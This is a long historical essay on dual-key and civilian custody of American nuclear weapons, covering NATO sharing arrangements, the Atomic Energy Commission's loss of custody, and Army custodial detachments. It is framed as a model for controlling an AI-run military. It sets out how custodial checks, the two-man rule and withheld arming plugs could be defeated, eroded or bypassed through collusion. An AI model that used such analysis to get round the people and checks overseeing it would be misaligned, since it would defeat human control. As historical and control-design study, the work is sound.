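# Dual-key custody of NATO nuclear weapons and its use as a model for AI-run militaries

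## How NATO allies came to operate weapons they did not own

Nuclear sharing is an arrangement in which a country without nuclear weapons operates the aircraft, missiles or guns that would deliver another country's warheads in a war. The United States began nuclear sharing with its NATO allies in the late 1950s, and a smaller version continues at European air bases. The allies owned the delivery systems and supplied the crews. Small American units called custodial detachments lived alongside those crews, guarded the warheads, and could hand them over only after an American order. The arrangement is usually called "dual key", after missile launchers that needed one key from each country, though people also use the term for any set-up in which both countries must act before a weapon can go off.

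The case is well documented because American officials and members of Congress argued about it for years, and the government has since declassified much of what they wrote. It also bears on the newer question of whether an independent custodian could prevent unauthorized access to dangerous assets by a military organization in which AI systems do most of the planning, reporting and operating.

### Warhead, delivery system and release order

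A nuclear attack requires a warhead, a delivery system to carry it to the target, and an order. The delivery system may be a missile, an artillery piece or an aircraft, and attaching the warhead to it is called mating. The order, called release, is an authenticated message that permits whoever holds the warhead to hand it over or enable it.

The delivery system, the warhead and the release order can be separated fairly easily. A rocket battery with no warheads can drill and pass inspections for years without being able to carry out a nuclear strike. Withholding the release order is the weakest safeguard because the order is only information, and someone who has everything else needed to fire can choose to act without it. Placing the warhead with a separate organization backs the rule "do not fire without an order" with a physical obstacle, because the operating force (the organization that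 runs the delivery systems) lacks a part it needs. That part can be smaller than the warhead. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an internal account once classified top secret, describes custodians who kept back only the nuclear capsule or, in later designs, the arming plug, a removable component without which the weapon cannot detonate.

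Officials used the terms possession, custody and control to describe the arrangements, and did not always distinguish between them. Possession is the legal term in the Atomic Energy Act, the relevant American statute. Custody means guarding a weapon and deciding who gets access to it. Control is a looser, broader term for the power to determine whether anyone uses the weapon at all. An American sergeant guarding a bomb in a bunker has custody, so he can prevent its use, but he has neither the aircraft nor the authority to use it himself. Control lies partly with the ally, which can refuse to fly, and partly with the American president, who can refuse to release the weapon. The Department of Defense made the same distinction when it looked back on its own disputes in Washington, where it had won custody of the weapons by 1961 and was about to lose the larger fight for control. NATO still does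 not separate the two terms, stating that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its bombs in Europe.

The separation also applied to some American forces. As late as January 1969, the state National Guard manned more than half of the active air defence units in the continental United States, but it could not have custody of the warheads for its own Nike Hercules missiles. Guardsmen were not employees of the Defense Department, so a custodial detachment at each site controlled access to the arming plug. The Guard still took its operational orders from the North American air defence command.

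Any system like this must ensure that the weapons work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. The first requirement means that the order gets through, the custodian is present and awake, and the crew knows how to respond. The second means preventing use through accident, theft, a rogue crew or a misread message. Storing a warhead in pieces in a distant vault meets the second requirement very well but the first badly, and mounting it on a fuelled missile does the opposite. The Department of Defense stated that quick reaction and swift release are not compatible with the requirements for safety against inadvertent detonation or launch. Most later arguments about custody were about how to trade readiness against safety.

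### The law as it stood, and the Paris meeting of December 1957

Section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 limited how far the United States could go in sharing nuclear weapons with its allies. Its current text, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, makes it unlawful for any person to manufacture, transfer, acquire or possess an atomic weapon except as section 91 provides. Congress has added to the list of forbidden acts since 1954, and only in 2004 did it explicitly extend the ban to conduct outside the United States. But the original act already banned possession, well before the Non-Proliferation Treaty put a similar rule into international law, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional body that oversaw nuclear weapons matters, took "any person" to include a foreign government. Section 91 currently lets the president direct the delivery of atomic weapons to the Defense Department,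 but it doesn't let the president deliver a complete weapon to an ally.

Two other changes in 1954 made sharing possible within that limit. The Defense Department could now give allies the atomic information they needed for planning, training and defence. Congress also adopted a new definition of "atomic weapon", which the Department of Defense calls somewhat obscure. It allowed officials to treat the warhead separately from the missile that carried it, including when transferring ownership. If the missile had counted as part of the weapon, no ally could have owned one. In return, the Defense Department had to keep the Joint Committee fully and currently informed, and agreements on atomic cooperation had to remain before the committee for thirty days.

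The military pressure came from NATO's own plans. The allies had failed to raise the conventional forces they had promised, and in late 1954 the Eisenhower administration decided to make nuclear weapons available to NATO forces to compensate. NATO's strategic concept then required its supreme commander to count on tactical nuclear weapons from the start of a war. American warheads had been arriving in Europe since September 1954, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, who track nuclear forces for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but the allies had no assured way to get hold of them. In the record of the National Security Council (1957) for 12 December, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles traces the idea of a NATO atomic stockpile to the French, who had proposed it at a meeting in Bonn that May.

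In July 1957 Dulles disclosed that Washington was studying a more generous scheme, which would transfer custody to NATO itself. By November the Soviet launch of Sputnik had made the allies more anxious, but *Missile Bases In Europe Planned*, a press report of that month held by Papers Past, says he doubted the need to change a system in which American forces kept technical custody of warheads sent abroad. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wrote the version that prevailed that same month. Under it the United States would supply the people who guarded and maintained the weapons, as its law required. The allies would build the extra storage sites, provide their external security, and supply housing and administrative facilities for the Americans inside. Dulles explained to the National Security Council that allied units would train on the delivery systems without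 the warheads.

Heads of government met in Paris from 16 to 19 December and accepted Dulles's offer. NATO's *Final Communiqué* (1957) announced stocks of warheads "readily available for the defence of the Alliance in case of need", and intermediate-range ballistic missiles at the disposal of the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), NATO's senior military commander. The custody condition came from Dulles's offer, and the word "custody" does not appear in the communiqué. The communiqué left the arrangements for deployment and use to NATO's defence plans and to agreement with "the states directly concerned".

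The allies differed in their willingness to host nuclear weapons. Time's *The Paris Conference* reports that Norway's prime minister, Einar Gerhardsen, refused both atomic stockpiles and launching sites on Norwegian soil. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, the West German and Italian governments accepted American requests to store nuclear weapons without asking when or how they might be used.

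SACEUR was always an American officer who also commanded US forces in Europe, so he had two roles in the planned handover of nuclear weapons. As SACEUR, he drew up the plans, dividing a yearly allocation of weapons among fixed strike programmes, a reserve and the regional commands. As the American commander, he placed those weapons with custodial detachments near the units that would fire them. If authority to use nuclear weapons arrived, he would receive it as SACEUR and then, as the American commander, tell the detachments to release the weapons. The custodians therefore took their orders through an American chain of command, although they served a NATO plan. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the plan required warheads and delivery vehicles to stay separate until the weapons were released, after which they would come under NATO control.

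Alberque (2026), in *The History, Law and Governance of NATO Nuclear Sharing*, writes that the custodial strategy was meant to keep allies from the warheads outside of conflict and to comply with American law against the spread of nuclear weapons. Both purposes concern peacetime, and the system was not designed to withhold warheads from an ally once a war had begun and the president had given approval.

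### What Congress heard in 1958

After the Paris meeting, the administration asked Congress for wider powers, and the amendments became law on 2 July 1958. They allowed the United States to transfer the non-nuclear parts of weapons and weapons systems to cooperating nations, along with much more design information. Some scientists objected that this would speed the arms race and help a fourth country, and then others, build bombs.

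Defense Department witnesses responded by assuring the Joint Committee that nuclear components would remain in custody separate from the aircraft or missile that would carry them. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the committee, later recalled officials stating "time after time" that the amended law would not let a complete weapon, or its nuclear components, get beyond the custody of American forces. The committee relied on these assurances when it defended the bill. It also doubled the waiting period for military cooperation agreements to sixty days and gave the two houses of Congress the power to block an agreement by joint vote.

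Section 92 forbids possession but does not specify how far a warhead must be from an aeroplane. The promise to keep the two physically separate was made only in testimony. An official who believed that the United States still "possessed" a bomb hanging under an allied wing could therefore think he was obeying the law while doing what the witnesses had said would not happen. By 1960 the Joint Committee was accusing the executive branch of doing this.

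### Six kinds of agreement

Putting American warheads beside allied forces took a stack of legal instruments. The Department of Defense distinguishes six.

| Agreement | What it settled |
|---|---|
| Mutual security agreement | Supply of American equipment to an ally, including delivery systems |
| Status of forces agreement | Legal rights of American troops stationed in the country |
| Storage agreement | Storage of nuclear weapons for American forces in the country |
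| Agreement for cooperation | Transfer of secret atomic information and related equipment; open to review by Congress |
| Stockpile agreement | Introduction, storage, custody, security and release of weapons for the ally's own forces |
| Service-to-service technical arrangement | Operating procedures, maintenance, housing, roads, communications, and each side's duties from storage site to target |

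Before weapons could be sent abroad to support an ally's forces, the rules required an agreement for cooperation, a stockpile agreement, a technical arrangement and the president's approval. These requirements remain in place. The details of the technical arrangements are still highly classified, but Kristensen and colleagues list code names for them: Toolchest for Germany and Stone Ax for Italy.

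A State Department paper of 28 February 1961 concedes that the government-to-government stockpile agreements neither defined nor implied how American control would operate. It quotes the typical clauses. One made the United States responsible for custody and promised personnel for the purpose. Another provided that the weapons, when released "by appropriate authority", would follow procedures that SACEUR had established. The lack of detail benefited Washington, which had not committed to hand over the weapons at any particular time and could use any custodial method its law allowed. But it left the officers who wrote the technical arrangements to settle every practical question, such as how many guards there would be, where they would stand and what exactly they would hold on to.

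The State Department did not see those arrangements for years. It had concluded the stockpile agreements without asking for custodial details, and when it did ask, the Defense Department took until 30 January 1961 to send copies. According to the paper, documents would not be enough, because once one accepted that a warhead could sit on a missile in peacetime, it was "virtually impossible" to judge a particular arrangement without going to look at it. The Joint Committee proposed moving the basic rules on custody into agreements between governments, where Congress could review them.

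The United States made some of its early nuclear arrangements with allies informally. In 1947 the chiefs of the British and American air forces agreed orally to build atomic storage in Britain. When an American general later discussed the arrangements with Winston Churchill, then prime minister, Churchill also approved them orally. The Department of Defense admits to a "decided lack" of written policy guidance from the executive branch in this area, and without it the armed services sometimes took different approaches.

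### "An act of force"

The Atomic Energy Act does not use the word "custody." SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters, defined it as enough American control over access to the weapons that "it would take an act of force" to obtain them, or information about them, without proper authorization. The Department of Defense notes that nobody specified how much force.

The definition requires an act of force but does not specify how difficult that act must be. It covers a defended bunker that a company of infantry would have to storm, and also a site where a pilot would only have to shove a lone sentry off a ladder. An inspector who knows only that a weapon is "in US custody" therefore cannot tell which kind of site he is dealing with.

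The test does rule out quiet acquisition. An allied commander could not get a warhead through a routine order or a gradual loosening of local habits, because someone would first have to overpower American soldiers, and everyone would know. The Defense Department made the political side of this explicit in 1960, when it required arrangements under which unauthorized access would take a breach of international agreement as well as force. This was a serious deterrent to an allied government that depended on American protection, but it would have meant much less to a few rogue officers or to a government that had already decided to break with Washington. Against them, security depended on the guards on duty, and the weapons did not yet have coded locks to make a stolen one hard to use.

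Under the rules accompanying the definition, the user nation (the ally whose forces would deliver the weapon) was responsible for security against enemy troops, saboteurs and paramilitary forces. This division of labour made sense because the ally had the soldiers and the Americans were few. But it also meant that the armed men nearest the American custodians belonged to the force whose access the custodians were there to restrict. That force also supplied the custodians' quarters.

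The last of the rules defining custody required it to be consistent with military readiness, including short reaction times and the dispersal of weapons. By 1960 the Defense Department had a standing instruction for custodians to remove one essential component from each weapon and keep it separate until release, whenever they could do so without "gross violation of the principle of military readiness". The exception applied to the missiles and aircraft on the shortest alert, which were also those that allied crews could have launched soonest.

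## Civilian custody of the American stockpile, 1947 to 1961

Before the United States put custodians between its allies and its warheads, it tried a similar arrangement with its own armed forces. From 1947 a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the country's nuclear weapons while the military held the aircraft that would drop them. By 1961 the military also held about nine-tenths of the weapons. *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein 2012) traces this change to a series of small decisions, each of which gave the armed forces a little more of the stockpile.

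### Eleven civilians and five hundred soldiers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians, responsible for building and keeping nuclear weapons. It also allowed the president to order their delivery to the armed forces. In April 1947 the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told President Truman that the country had about 13 bombs. None was assembled, and no team was competent to assemble them. Civilian custody did little to reduce military readiness while an atomic attack would have taken weeks to prepare anyway.

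The armed services still asked for the weapons. General Kenneth Nichols, who ran their joint atomic organization, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, drafted the case in 1948, and the Department of Defense quotes it at length. Nichols wanted a single chain of authority from the president down to the units that would fight. He argued that if one function had "two masters", someone might fail to act on an essential matter, probably out of confusion rather than ill will. He added that planners needed to know every weapon's location and condition, and that crews had to handle real weapons before they could trust them.

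The Commission's reply was largely technical. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and he wanted skilled people to inspect them because inspection led to better designs. Lilienthal had other reasons. According to Wellerstein, Lilienthal's journals show that he believed the military was far too eager to use the bomb and that he was determined to protect the new agency's standing.

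Defense Secretary James Forrestal took the dispute to Truman in July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and lost. Truman said publicly that the custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities. In his letter to Forrestal, he also gave practical reasons, including the close relation between custody and weapons research.

The technical argument did not last long. By 1950 the Special Weapons Project had about 1,500 trained people, who were already inspecting and maintaining the stockpile under Commission supervision. The Commission did not have the staff to do this work itself and had no plan to find them. At one permanent storage site, code-named Baker, the Commission had eleven employees and the military had about 500, roughly 200 of them guards. The Commission's employees there could refuse a request for a weapon and report it to Washington, but they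 could not have stopped the military personnel from taking one.

General Curtis LeMay, who took over the Air Force's nuclear bombers in 1948, saw that civilian custody could do little to stop him from taking the bombs. In Kohn and Harahan's *Strategic Air Warfare* (1988), a group interview with four retired generals, he recalls that his own troops guarded the bombs while a man from the Atomic Energy Commission held the key. LeMay sent someone to talk to this man, and they came to an understanding that LeMay would take the bombs if, for instance, Washington were destroyed one morning. LeMay says he "got no static" about this.

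The details are uncertain because LeMay was speaking decades later and could not remember the man's name. He had a serious reason for what he did, because his bombers were the only force that could respond quickly to a nuclear attack, and they could do nothing without weapons. But he told the interviewers that, under attack and without orders, he would in some circumstances have released the bombs himself. He had arranged matters so that he would not need the "act of force" mentioned in NATO's later definition of custody.

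### Keeping back the capsule

The design of early bombs made a stronger separation possible. The fissile material sat in a removable capsule, without which the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion. In some models, such as the Mark 5, the crew could insert the capsule during flight. The Commission could therefore keep only the capsule and let the rest of a bomb go to a distant base, where mechanics could maintain it and crews could practise with it.

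Truman began using this method in the summer of 1950, when he sent non-nuclear assemblies to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers while the capsules stayed in the United States with the Commission. A carrier that sailed for the Mediterranean that September carried eleven assemblies and no capsules. If the president approved, aircraft would fly the capsules out. Until they arrived, the ship's commander could not have obtained a usable bomb through an agreement with a local keyholder, because the capsules were still across the ocean.

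Civilian custody of some weapon parts meant that the military would need more time to get its weapons ready. In 1952 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked to store more weapons abroad, but Truman was reluctant. He said the services had assured him that they could move the missing parts quickly by air, so he saw no need to widen the area of risk. The Joint Chiefs answered that enemy action, poor communications and logistical problems would delay deliveries in the first days of a war, when the weapons mattered most. Neither side had experience of such a war, so both were guessing how well air transport would work.

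Truman had already made an exception in April 1951, during the Korean War, when he ordered the transfer of nine complete weapons to the Air Force, which moved them to Guam. Gordon Dean, who now chaired the Commission, had found out about the request on his own, and Truman had decided before they met. Dean said the transfer ended the Commission's civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve. Another commissioner already considered Commission custody "an empty concept".

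In September 1952 Truman approved a general rule giving the Defense Department custody of all nuclear weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as "operational flexibility and military readiness" required. The rule set no upper limit on the number inside the country.

President Eisenhower went further in June 1953 and authorized the deployment of capsules to match the assemblies already abroad, at places where the United States could decide alone. The Commission later explained in a short history of the dispute, attached to the 1961 White House *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, that the assemblies were of no use without capsules close at hand. The earlier deployment of assemblies, which were harmless by themselves, had thus become the argument for deploying the capsules. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) write in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic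 Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department, that officials "rigidly defended" civilian custody in the early years and then relaxed it "with surprising speed" as operational needs and the Soviet threat grew.

Later weapons had the fissile material sealed inside, so there was no capsule to withhold. Wellerstein points out that designers could have kept the parts separable if civilian custody had been the main concern, and that their choice partly reflected how far custody had already shifted to the military.

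### Commission detachments at military bases

By late 1954 the Defense Department was asking for enough weapons to bring its share to about half the stockpile. Lewis Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, suggested moving weapons to military bases while the Commission kept custody of them. The Commission gave way on most of the stockpile but opposed handing over thermonuclear weapons. In August 1955 Eisenhower compromised by dividing custody according to yield. The Commission would keep custody of weapons above 600 kilotons, about forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, even when they were on a military base or a warship.

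Interim rules of 6 September 1955 put a small Commission detachment at each base concerned. The capsules had to stay in a building or compartment that the Commission controlled, or with one of its custodians. Nobody could insert a capsule into a weapon unless the custodian approved and was present.

The rules were looser for other parts that contained nuclear material. These could leave the custodians' keeping for maintenance, readiness exercises and flights in tactical aircraft, or when a senior commander decided that an emergency required loading the bombs. Under the agreement, none of this counted as a transfer of custody. Custodians were to check periodically, as far as was "feasible and appropriate".

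The detachments relied on the Defense Department for nearly everything. The department provided their facilities and services and moved their capsules. The detachments depended "to a major degree" on military networks to communicate with the Commission, whose inspectors needed the department's clearance to visit them. If a base commander had tried to take the weapons, the custodian would probably have had to report it over the commander's own lines.

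The Joint Chiefs complained within six months. A custodian had to accompany every capsule, which complicated air shipments and the resupply of ships at sea. In April 1956 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Strauss a more specific objection. Crews had to fit the capsule into the bomb's insertion mechanism before they loaded the bomb. If they loaded bombs without capsules on an early warning, they would have to unload them once the president approved the transfer. If the aircraft then took off to escape an attack on the base, they would have to land before they could strike.

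Wilson concluded that the dual arrangement served no real purpose. It did cause the delay he described, but that delay was also how it protected against unauthorized use, because a bomber without its capsule could not attack on its commander's decision alone.

### Automatic transfer in an emergency

If war came, the Commission had to hand over its weapons to the military quickly. It had worked with the services on emergency transfer plans since 1948, rehearsing and revising them. In June 1955, shortly before the detachments went to the bases, a practice alert exposed potentially serious delays in authorizing a transfer and in notifying the people who had to carry it out. Both agencies wanted to eliminate these delays.

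Eisenhower approved their solution on 4 April 1956. Once a commander declared a defence emergency, every finished weapon in Commission custody would pass automatically to the Defense Department. The head of continental air defence, or any other senior commander who reported to the Joint Chiefs, could declare one without first asking the president. The custodians would begin the transfer when notice reached them through normal military channels.

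Transfer did not include permission to use the weapons, although Eisenhower gave advance authority at the same time for their use in the air defence of the United States. Automatic transfer still removed the physical obstacle to unauthorized use when a mistake was most likely. A commander who wrongly believed that war had begun could declare the emergency, send the notice over his own network and collect the weapons, and the custodian would have had no grounds to refuse. Separate communications for the Commission might have prevented some of the same delays while preserving its power to check the order.

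The Commission's own history says that the spring of 1956 ended any concerted effort on its part to invoke the principle of civilian control.

### Officers as the Commission's custodians

Wilson also proposed in his letter that military officers act as the Commission's agents. This would simplify supply, save money and help with secrecy, since a civilian's presence aboard a warship might reveal to an enemy that the ship carried nuclear weapons, however good his cover story. Wilson wrote that officers would be "equally amenable to orders and restrictions" on handling the weapons.

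The Commission accepted much of this on 4 June 1956. It withdrew its civilians from ships and from the vehicles and aircraft that carried weapons, and a designated officer exercised custody on its behalf. The new agreement also let crews load complete weapons. In February 1957, at Eisenhower's direction, designated officers took over at all the dispersed locations. The Commission still had custody of the largest bombs, but members of the armed forces exercised it.

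Wilson was probably right that on an ordinary day an officer would follow the Commission's rules as faithfully as a civilian. The trouble would come if a superior gave an order that conflicted with those rules. A civilian custodian depended on the Commission for his pay and promotion, while an officer who refused the order would risk his career. The officer would also have to rely mostly on information from his own service to decide whether his superior had exceeded his authority.

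Some of the separation survives under such an arrangement. A particular person still has to consent before anyone takes a weapon, and he has instructions to refuse without a valid transfer order. The outside agency keeps its own record of where the weapons are, so a missing one is more likely to be noticed. These safeguards help against theft, careless handling and a crew acting alone, but they offer little protection against a commander with authority over both the crew and the custodian. Even the 1955 rules had allowed the commander of a tactical aircraft to act as the Commission's agent for some of the parts he was carrying. The custodian and the operator were then the same man, so the record was the only safeguard left.

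A soldier could be an independent custodian if the force he was checking did not pay, promote or command him. The American soldiers who guarded warheads for NATO allies, at German missile sites for example, were independent of the allied forces in this way. An officer of the same standing at an American bomber base would have been a doubtful custodian, because he belonged to the military he was checking.

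The Commission never fully answered the other objection to its position, that the armed forces were already under civilian control. The president commanded them, and since 1947 the law had required a civilian secretary of defense. If civilian control meant only that civilians would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, the military could keep the weapons and follow civilian orders. The case for Commission custody had to be that a commander might not obey, or might not be able to reach anyone to ask. LeMay had planned for such a situation. But the Commission's 1961 history is mostly a chronology, and Belk, the White House aide who passed it on, called it a "rather poor way" of arguing for custody.

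### The remaining reserve

In February 1959 Eisenhower stopped assigning custody by yield and gave the Defense Department custody of all weapons at dispersed locations. The department then had about 82 percent of the stockpile, according to *Nuclear Weapons Databook* (Cochran, Arkin and colleagues, 1987). The Commission kept a reserve at storage sites in the United States.

A new memorandum took effect in March 1960 and dropped the automatic transfer. After a declaration of emergency, the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority now had to order the transfer. The order carried a code word that the Commission and the Defense Department had chosen together. The Commission gave the word to its custodians, and the Defense Department gave it to the Joint Chiefs and higher authorities. At the storage site, the military commander or his representative had to present a signed certificate containing the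 word, and the custodian would then release the weapons at once.

This was a better check than the one it replaced, because a custodian could compare the order with information from his own agency. He could confirm that the order was genuine but had no authority to judge whether it was wise. The Defense Department said it wanted to centralize authority in the Joint Chiefs. The Commission said the old agreement needed revising because its reserve had become so small.

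Presidential directives for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left the Commission with less than 10 percent of the stockpile. That could still have been a large number of weapons, since the arsenal had grown, by Wellerstein's figures, from about 1,000 bombs in 1953 to some 18,000 in 1961. But the armed forces already had the weapons they planned to use first, so the Commission could not have prevented a nuclear attack by withholding the rest.

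By fiscal year 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission held about 6 percent of the stockpile, or 1,800 warheads, all at eight Defense Department storage sites. Keeping two staffs at the same sites cost money, and on 10 February 1967 President Johnson ordered the Commission to transfer its remaining warheads to the Defense Department.

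## American custodial detachments with allied missile and artillery units

While the Atomic Energy Commission was giving up its weapons at home, the US Army was building a custodial organization in Europe. According to USArmyGermany's *59th Ordnance Brigade*, a collection of unit histories and veterans' accounts, the first American unit to support an ally with nuclear weapons was in Turkey by 23 June 1958. Others followed slowly, as Washington concluded the necessary agreements with each country.

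### A small American unit in an allied garrison

In April 1960 the Army placed these units under a single headquarters in Frankfurt, the Special Ammunition Support Command. By 1967 the command had ten artillery groups, which together ran 38 missile detachments. In 1972 the Army merged the command with the organization that ran its nuclear ammunition depots, and later renamed the combined unit the 59th Ordnance Brigade.

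A station list from June 1976 shows six US Army artillery groups with 33 missile detachments, of which 24 served Honest John rocket units and nine served air defence missile units. Two of the detachments were in the Netherlands and the rest were in West Germany. All but one were in a different town from their group headquarters, so the officer in charge usually had no American superior nearby. He still took his orders from the group, which answered to the US Army in Europe, and not from the allied commander whose base he shared.

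The detachments were small, probably with a few dozen people each, while an artillery battalion normally has several hundred. When the Army announced that it would disband the brigade, more than 2,900 soldiers were serving in five artillery groups, two ordnance battalions and a headquarters battalion, an average of roughly 360 per unit. Each group needed some of its soldiers for its headquarters and an ordnance company, and the rest were divided among its detachments.

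James Sisk commanded the American ordnance detachment at Flensburg, near the Danish border, from 1985 to 1987. By his account, his soldiers controlled the interior of the storage site, while German units provided the security outside. A German supply company provided all of the detachment's transport. According to USArmyGermany, the artillery command of each German corps included special units to move and secure nuclear warheads.

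The custodians also maintained the warheads and escorted them when they moved. A courier officer from the brigade, who counted more than 133 such missions and three crashes, recalls a helicopter coming down in a ploughed field with two warheads aboard. The crews parked a second helicopter tail to tail with the wreck and moved the warheads across. The guard force, which had been travelling in the second helicopter, had to stay behind. The courier's responsibility ended when another officer signed a receipt for the warheads at the destination. These receipts ensured that a particular person was always responsible for each weapon, even when the rest of the plan failed.

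### Guarding the site

The Defense Department set minimum standards for protecting nuclear weapons in a directive of August 1968, which appears in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology* (1973), the record of hearings on the nuclear stockpile. The directive required stricter protection for weapons outside the United States than for those at home. A foreign site had to have two barriers, each comparable to an eight-foot chain-link fence, between 15 and 150 feet apart. The ground on both sides had to be clear and lit, and the storage buildings needed intrusion alarms.

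The directive treats fences and alarms only as ways to help the guards by delaying and revealing an intruder, so it sets deadlines for reinforcements. An alert team of at least two guards had to arrive before an intruder could reach a weapon, and a backup team within twice the alert team's time. Overseas, a reserve force had to arrive within an hour and further troops within four hours. The alert and backup teams practised at least once a week.

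These measures do little against someone allowed inside, so the directive also imposed a "two-man concept." At least two authorized people had to be present whenever anyone was close enough to a weapon to have an opportunity to detonate it. Each had to know the task well enough to recognize a wrong or unauthorized step, and had to stand where he could see it. But a person who can recognize an unauthorized step has much of the knowledge he would need to take one, and the rule gave no protection if both people agreed to break it.

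Secrecy was harder to maintain outside the fence. In 1967 Senator Stuart Symington, who later chaired the 1973 hearings, watched a missile drill in Europe that his hosts described as highly secret. The crew ran to their posts and went through every step short of firing. Symington then noticed scores of civilians watching from the slopes around the site. When he asked about them, the general in charge replied that the local people were "very homogeneous".

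### Screening the custodians

The armed services screened everyone who had access to nuclear weapons or a part in the release process, first under the human reliability program and later under the personnel reliability program. People in the most sensitive posts, which combined technical knowledge of a weapon with access to one, had to pass a full background investigation before they started. Their supervisors and medical officers then watched them for erratic behaviour and for personal problems that might expose them to blackmail.

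Carl Walske, the Defense Department's senior official for atomic weapons, reported to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that in 1972 the program covered 119,492 people across all the services and disqualified 3,647 of them, about 3 percent. Drug abuse accounted for 748 of the disqualifications. In the Army, which supplied the detachments at allied missile and artillery sites, it was the most common reason, at 39 percent.

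General Andrew Goodpaster, then SACEUR, later supplied figures for American forces in Europe, including those that served purely American units. Since 1971 the program had removed 512 people from the Army there, 724 from the Air Force and 11 from naval posts ashore. Drug abuse was the reason for 193 of the Army's removals and 149 of the Air Force's. Symington, who had heard about drug use at one nuclear base from a sergeant stationed there, asked whether anyone had worked directly with the weapons while under the influence of drugs. The written answer was that no such incident had occurred. This is hard to accept at face value, because the program had already accepted the people it later removed, and some of them had presumably used drugs while they still held nuclear duties. The answer probably meant that nobody had caught them working under the influence.

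Screening matters most against collusion, which the two-man rule cannot prevent. If 3 percent of custodians were unfit at a given time and commanders paired them at random, about one pair in 1,100 would have two unfit members. In practice the risk would have been higher, because drug use and grievances spread among people who shared a barracks, and a small detachment had few people to choose from.

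The program also had to identify people who would not act when they should. Symington had received letters from people who said they would refuse an order to fire. A custodian who thought the same way could have withheld warheads from an ally after a valid release, and neither the fences nor the two-man rule would have prevented it.

Inspectors visited the detachments often. Sisk later served on a team that visited each of the brigade's units shortly before its official inspection and checked personnel and medical records, convoys, maintenance, war plans and relations with the host unit. The brigade commander used such teams to reduce failures. They probably raised standards, but they also meant that inspectors from higher headquarters saw each detachment at its best.

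### The four-step sequence

Besides using guards and screening, the custodians made sure that any of the slower weapons in front of an allied crew would not work. The Department of Defense described this procedure in 1960 while defending its custody arrangements to Congress. The procedure applied to the Honest John, an unguided rocket fired from a truck; the Corporal and Lacrosse guided missiles; and the 8-inch howitzer, a heavy gun that could fire a nuclear shell.

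1. In normal peacetime conditions, the custodians kept the warheads or shells in storage, apart from the missiles and guns.
2. In an advanced state of alert, the units could mate a warhead with its delivery system, but only on the specific authority of the American commander responsible, who in Europe was the US commander-in-chief.
3. While the weapon stood mated, the custodian kept its nuclear capsule, or the arming plug of a sealed weapon, separately from it.
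4. When the release order arrived and he had authenticated it, the custodian inserted the capsule or plug.

The procedure allowed an allied battery to do most of its preparation before anyone had decided to use nuclear weapons. The crew could have a rocket on its launcher with the warhead attached, but it could not cause a nuclear explosion until an American performed a quick final step.

Withholding a part protects a weapon better than guarding a complete one because the weapon stays inert even if the custodian does nothing. A sentry beside a complete weapon has to notice a theft and stop it, and he fails if he is asleep, outnumbered or dead. With the plug held elsewhere, an allied crew that got past the sentry could not detonate the warhead without also finding the plug and taking it from people who by then had reason to hide it. The crew would also have known little about the warhead's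 design. Members of Congress who toured the sites in late 1960 found that allied operating personnel had received little or no secret atomic information.

The missing part was most useful after the weapons left storage. In an alert, a battery would take its missiles to firing positions that had no permanent fences, alarms or floodlights. The custodians would be in the field with a much larger allied unit during a crisis, with warheads already on the launchers. Armed guards alone would have been a weak safeguard then.

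Still, anyone who took a capsule or plug from the custodian could do what the custodian could have done with it, and the custodians had to keep it near enough to insert when the order came. The procedure therefore increased the force needed for a seizure without making one impossible, which was all that SHAPE's definition of custody required.

The Department of Defense said this sequence suited forces that could expect several hours' warning of an attack. A unit needed that time to bring the warheads out of storage and mate them. If an attack came with less warning, some warheads might still be in their bunkers when the release order arrived. A commander worried about this would be tempted to order mating early and keep the weapons mated longer.

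In Europe, SACEUR both decided when to mate the warheads to the missiles and was responsible for having the weapons ready. The technical arrangements for the Honest John and the Corporal allowed mating when he specifically authorized it as the American commander. He and the Joint Chiefs had authorized these arrangements without specific approval from the secretary of defense. SACEUR could therefore decide how long the warheads stayed on allied missiles with only the withheld part and the guards to prevent their use.

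### Nike Hercules

The Nike Hercules was an anti-aircraft missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. Its crews could not wait several hours for warheads because bombers might arrive soon after radar detected them, so some missiles had to be on their launchers with warheads attached at all times. This removed the first two steps of the sequence, since the warheads were already on these missiles on an ordinary day and no senior commander had to decide that a crisis justified attaching them.

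To compensate, the custodians kept the arming plug, as at the National Guard's Nike sites. They also kept the rocket motor's igniters and the plugs that closed the igniter openings, so the missile could not take off, and they controlled the firing console. An allied crew would have had to defeat all of these controls to launch a working nuclear missile on its own.

The igniters and the console prevented an unauthorized launch but not theft of the warhead. The custodians relied on the arming plug and their guards against a thief. The console was secure only while an American was there to keep others away from it, whereas the igniters and the plug were safeguards even when nobody was watching the missile.

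The custodians had to be able to undo all of this before the bombers passed, so they needed to stay close to the launchers around the clock with the missing parts at hand. The Department of Defense called the three controls "positive and absolute". They did prevent the allied unit from using the missile without the custodians' cooperation, but a few Americans at the launcher would have had little chance of keeping the parts if the unit had attacked them.

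The department considered it impractical to withhold any part of some weapons on even shorter alert, such as the Thor and Jupiter ballistic missiles.

### If a site was about to fall

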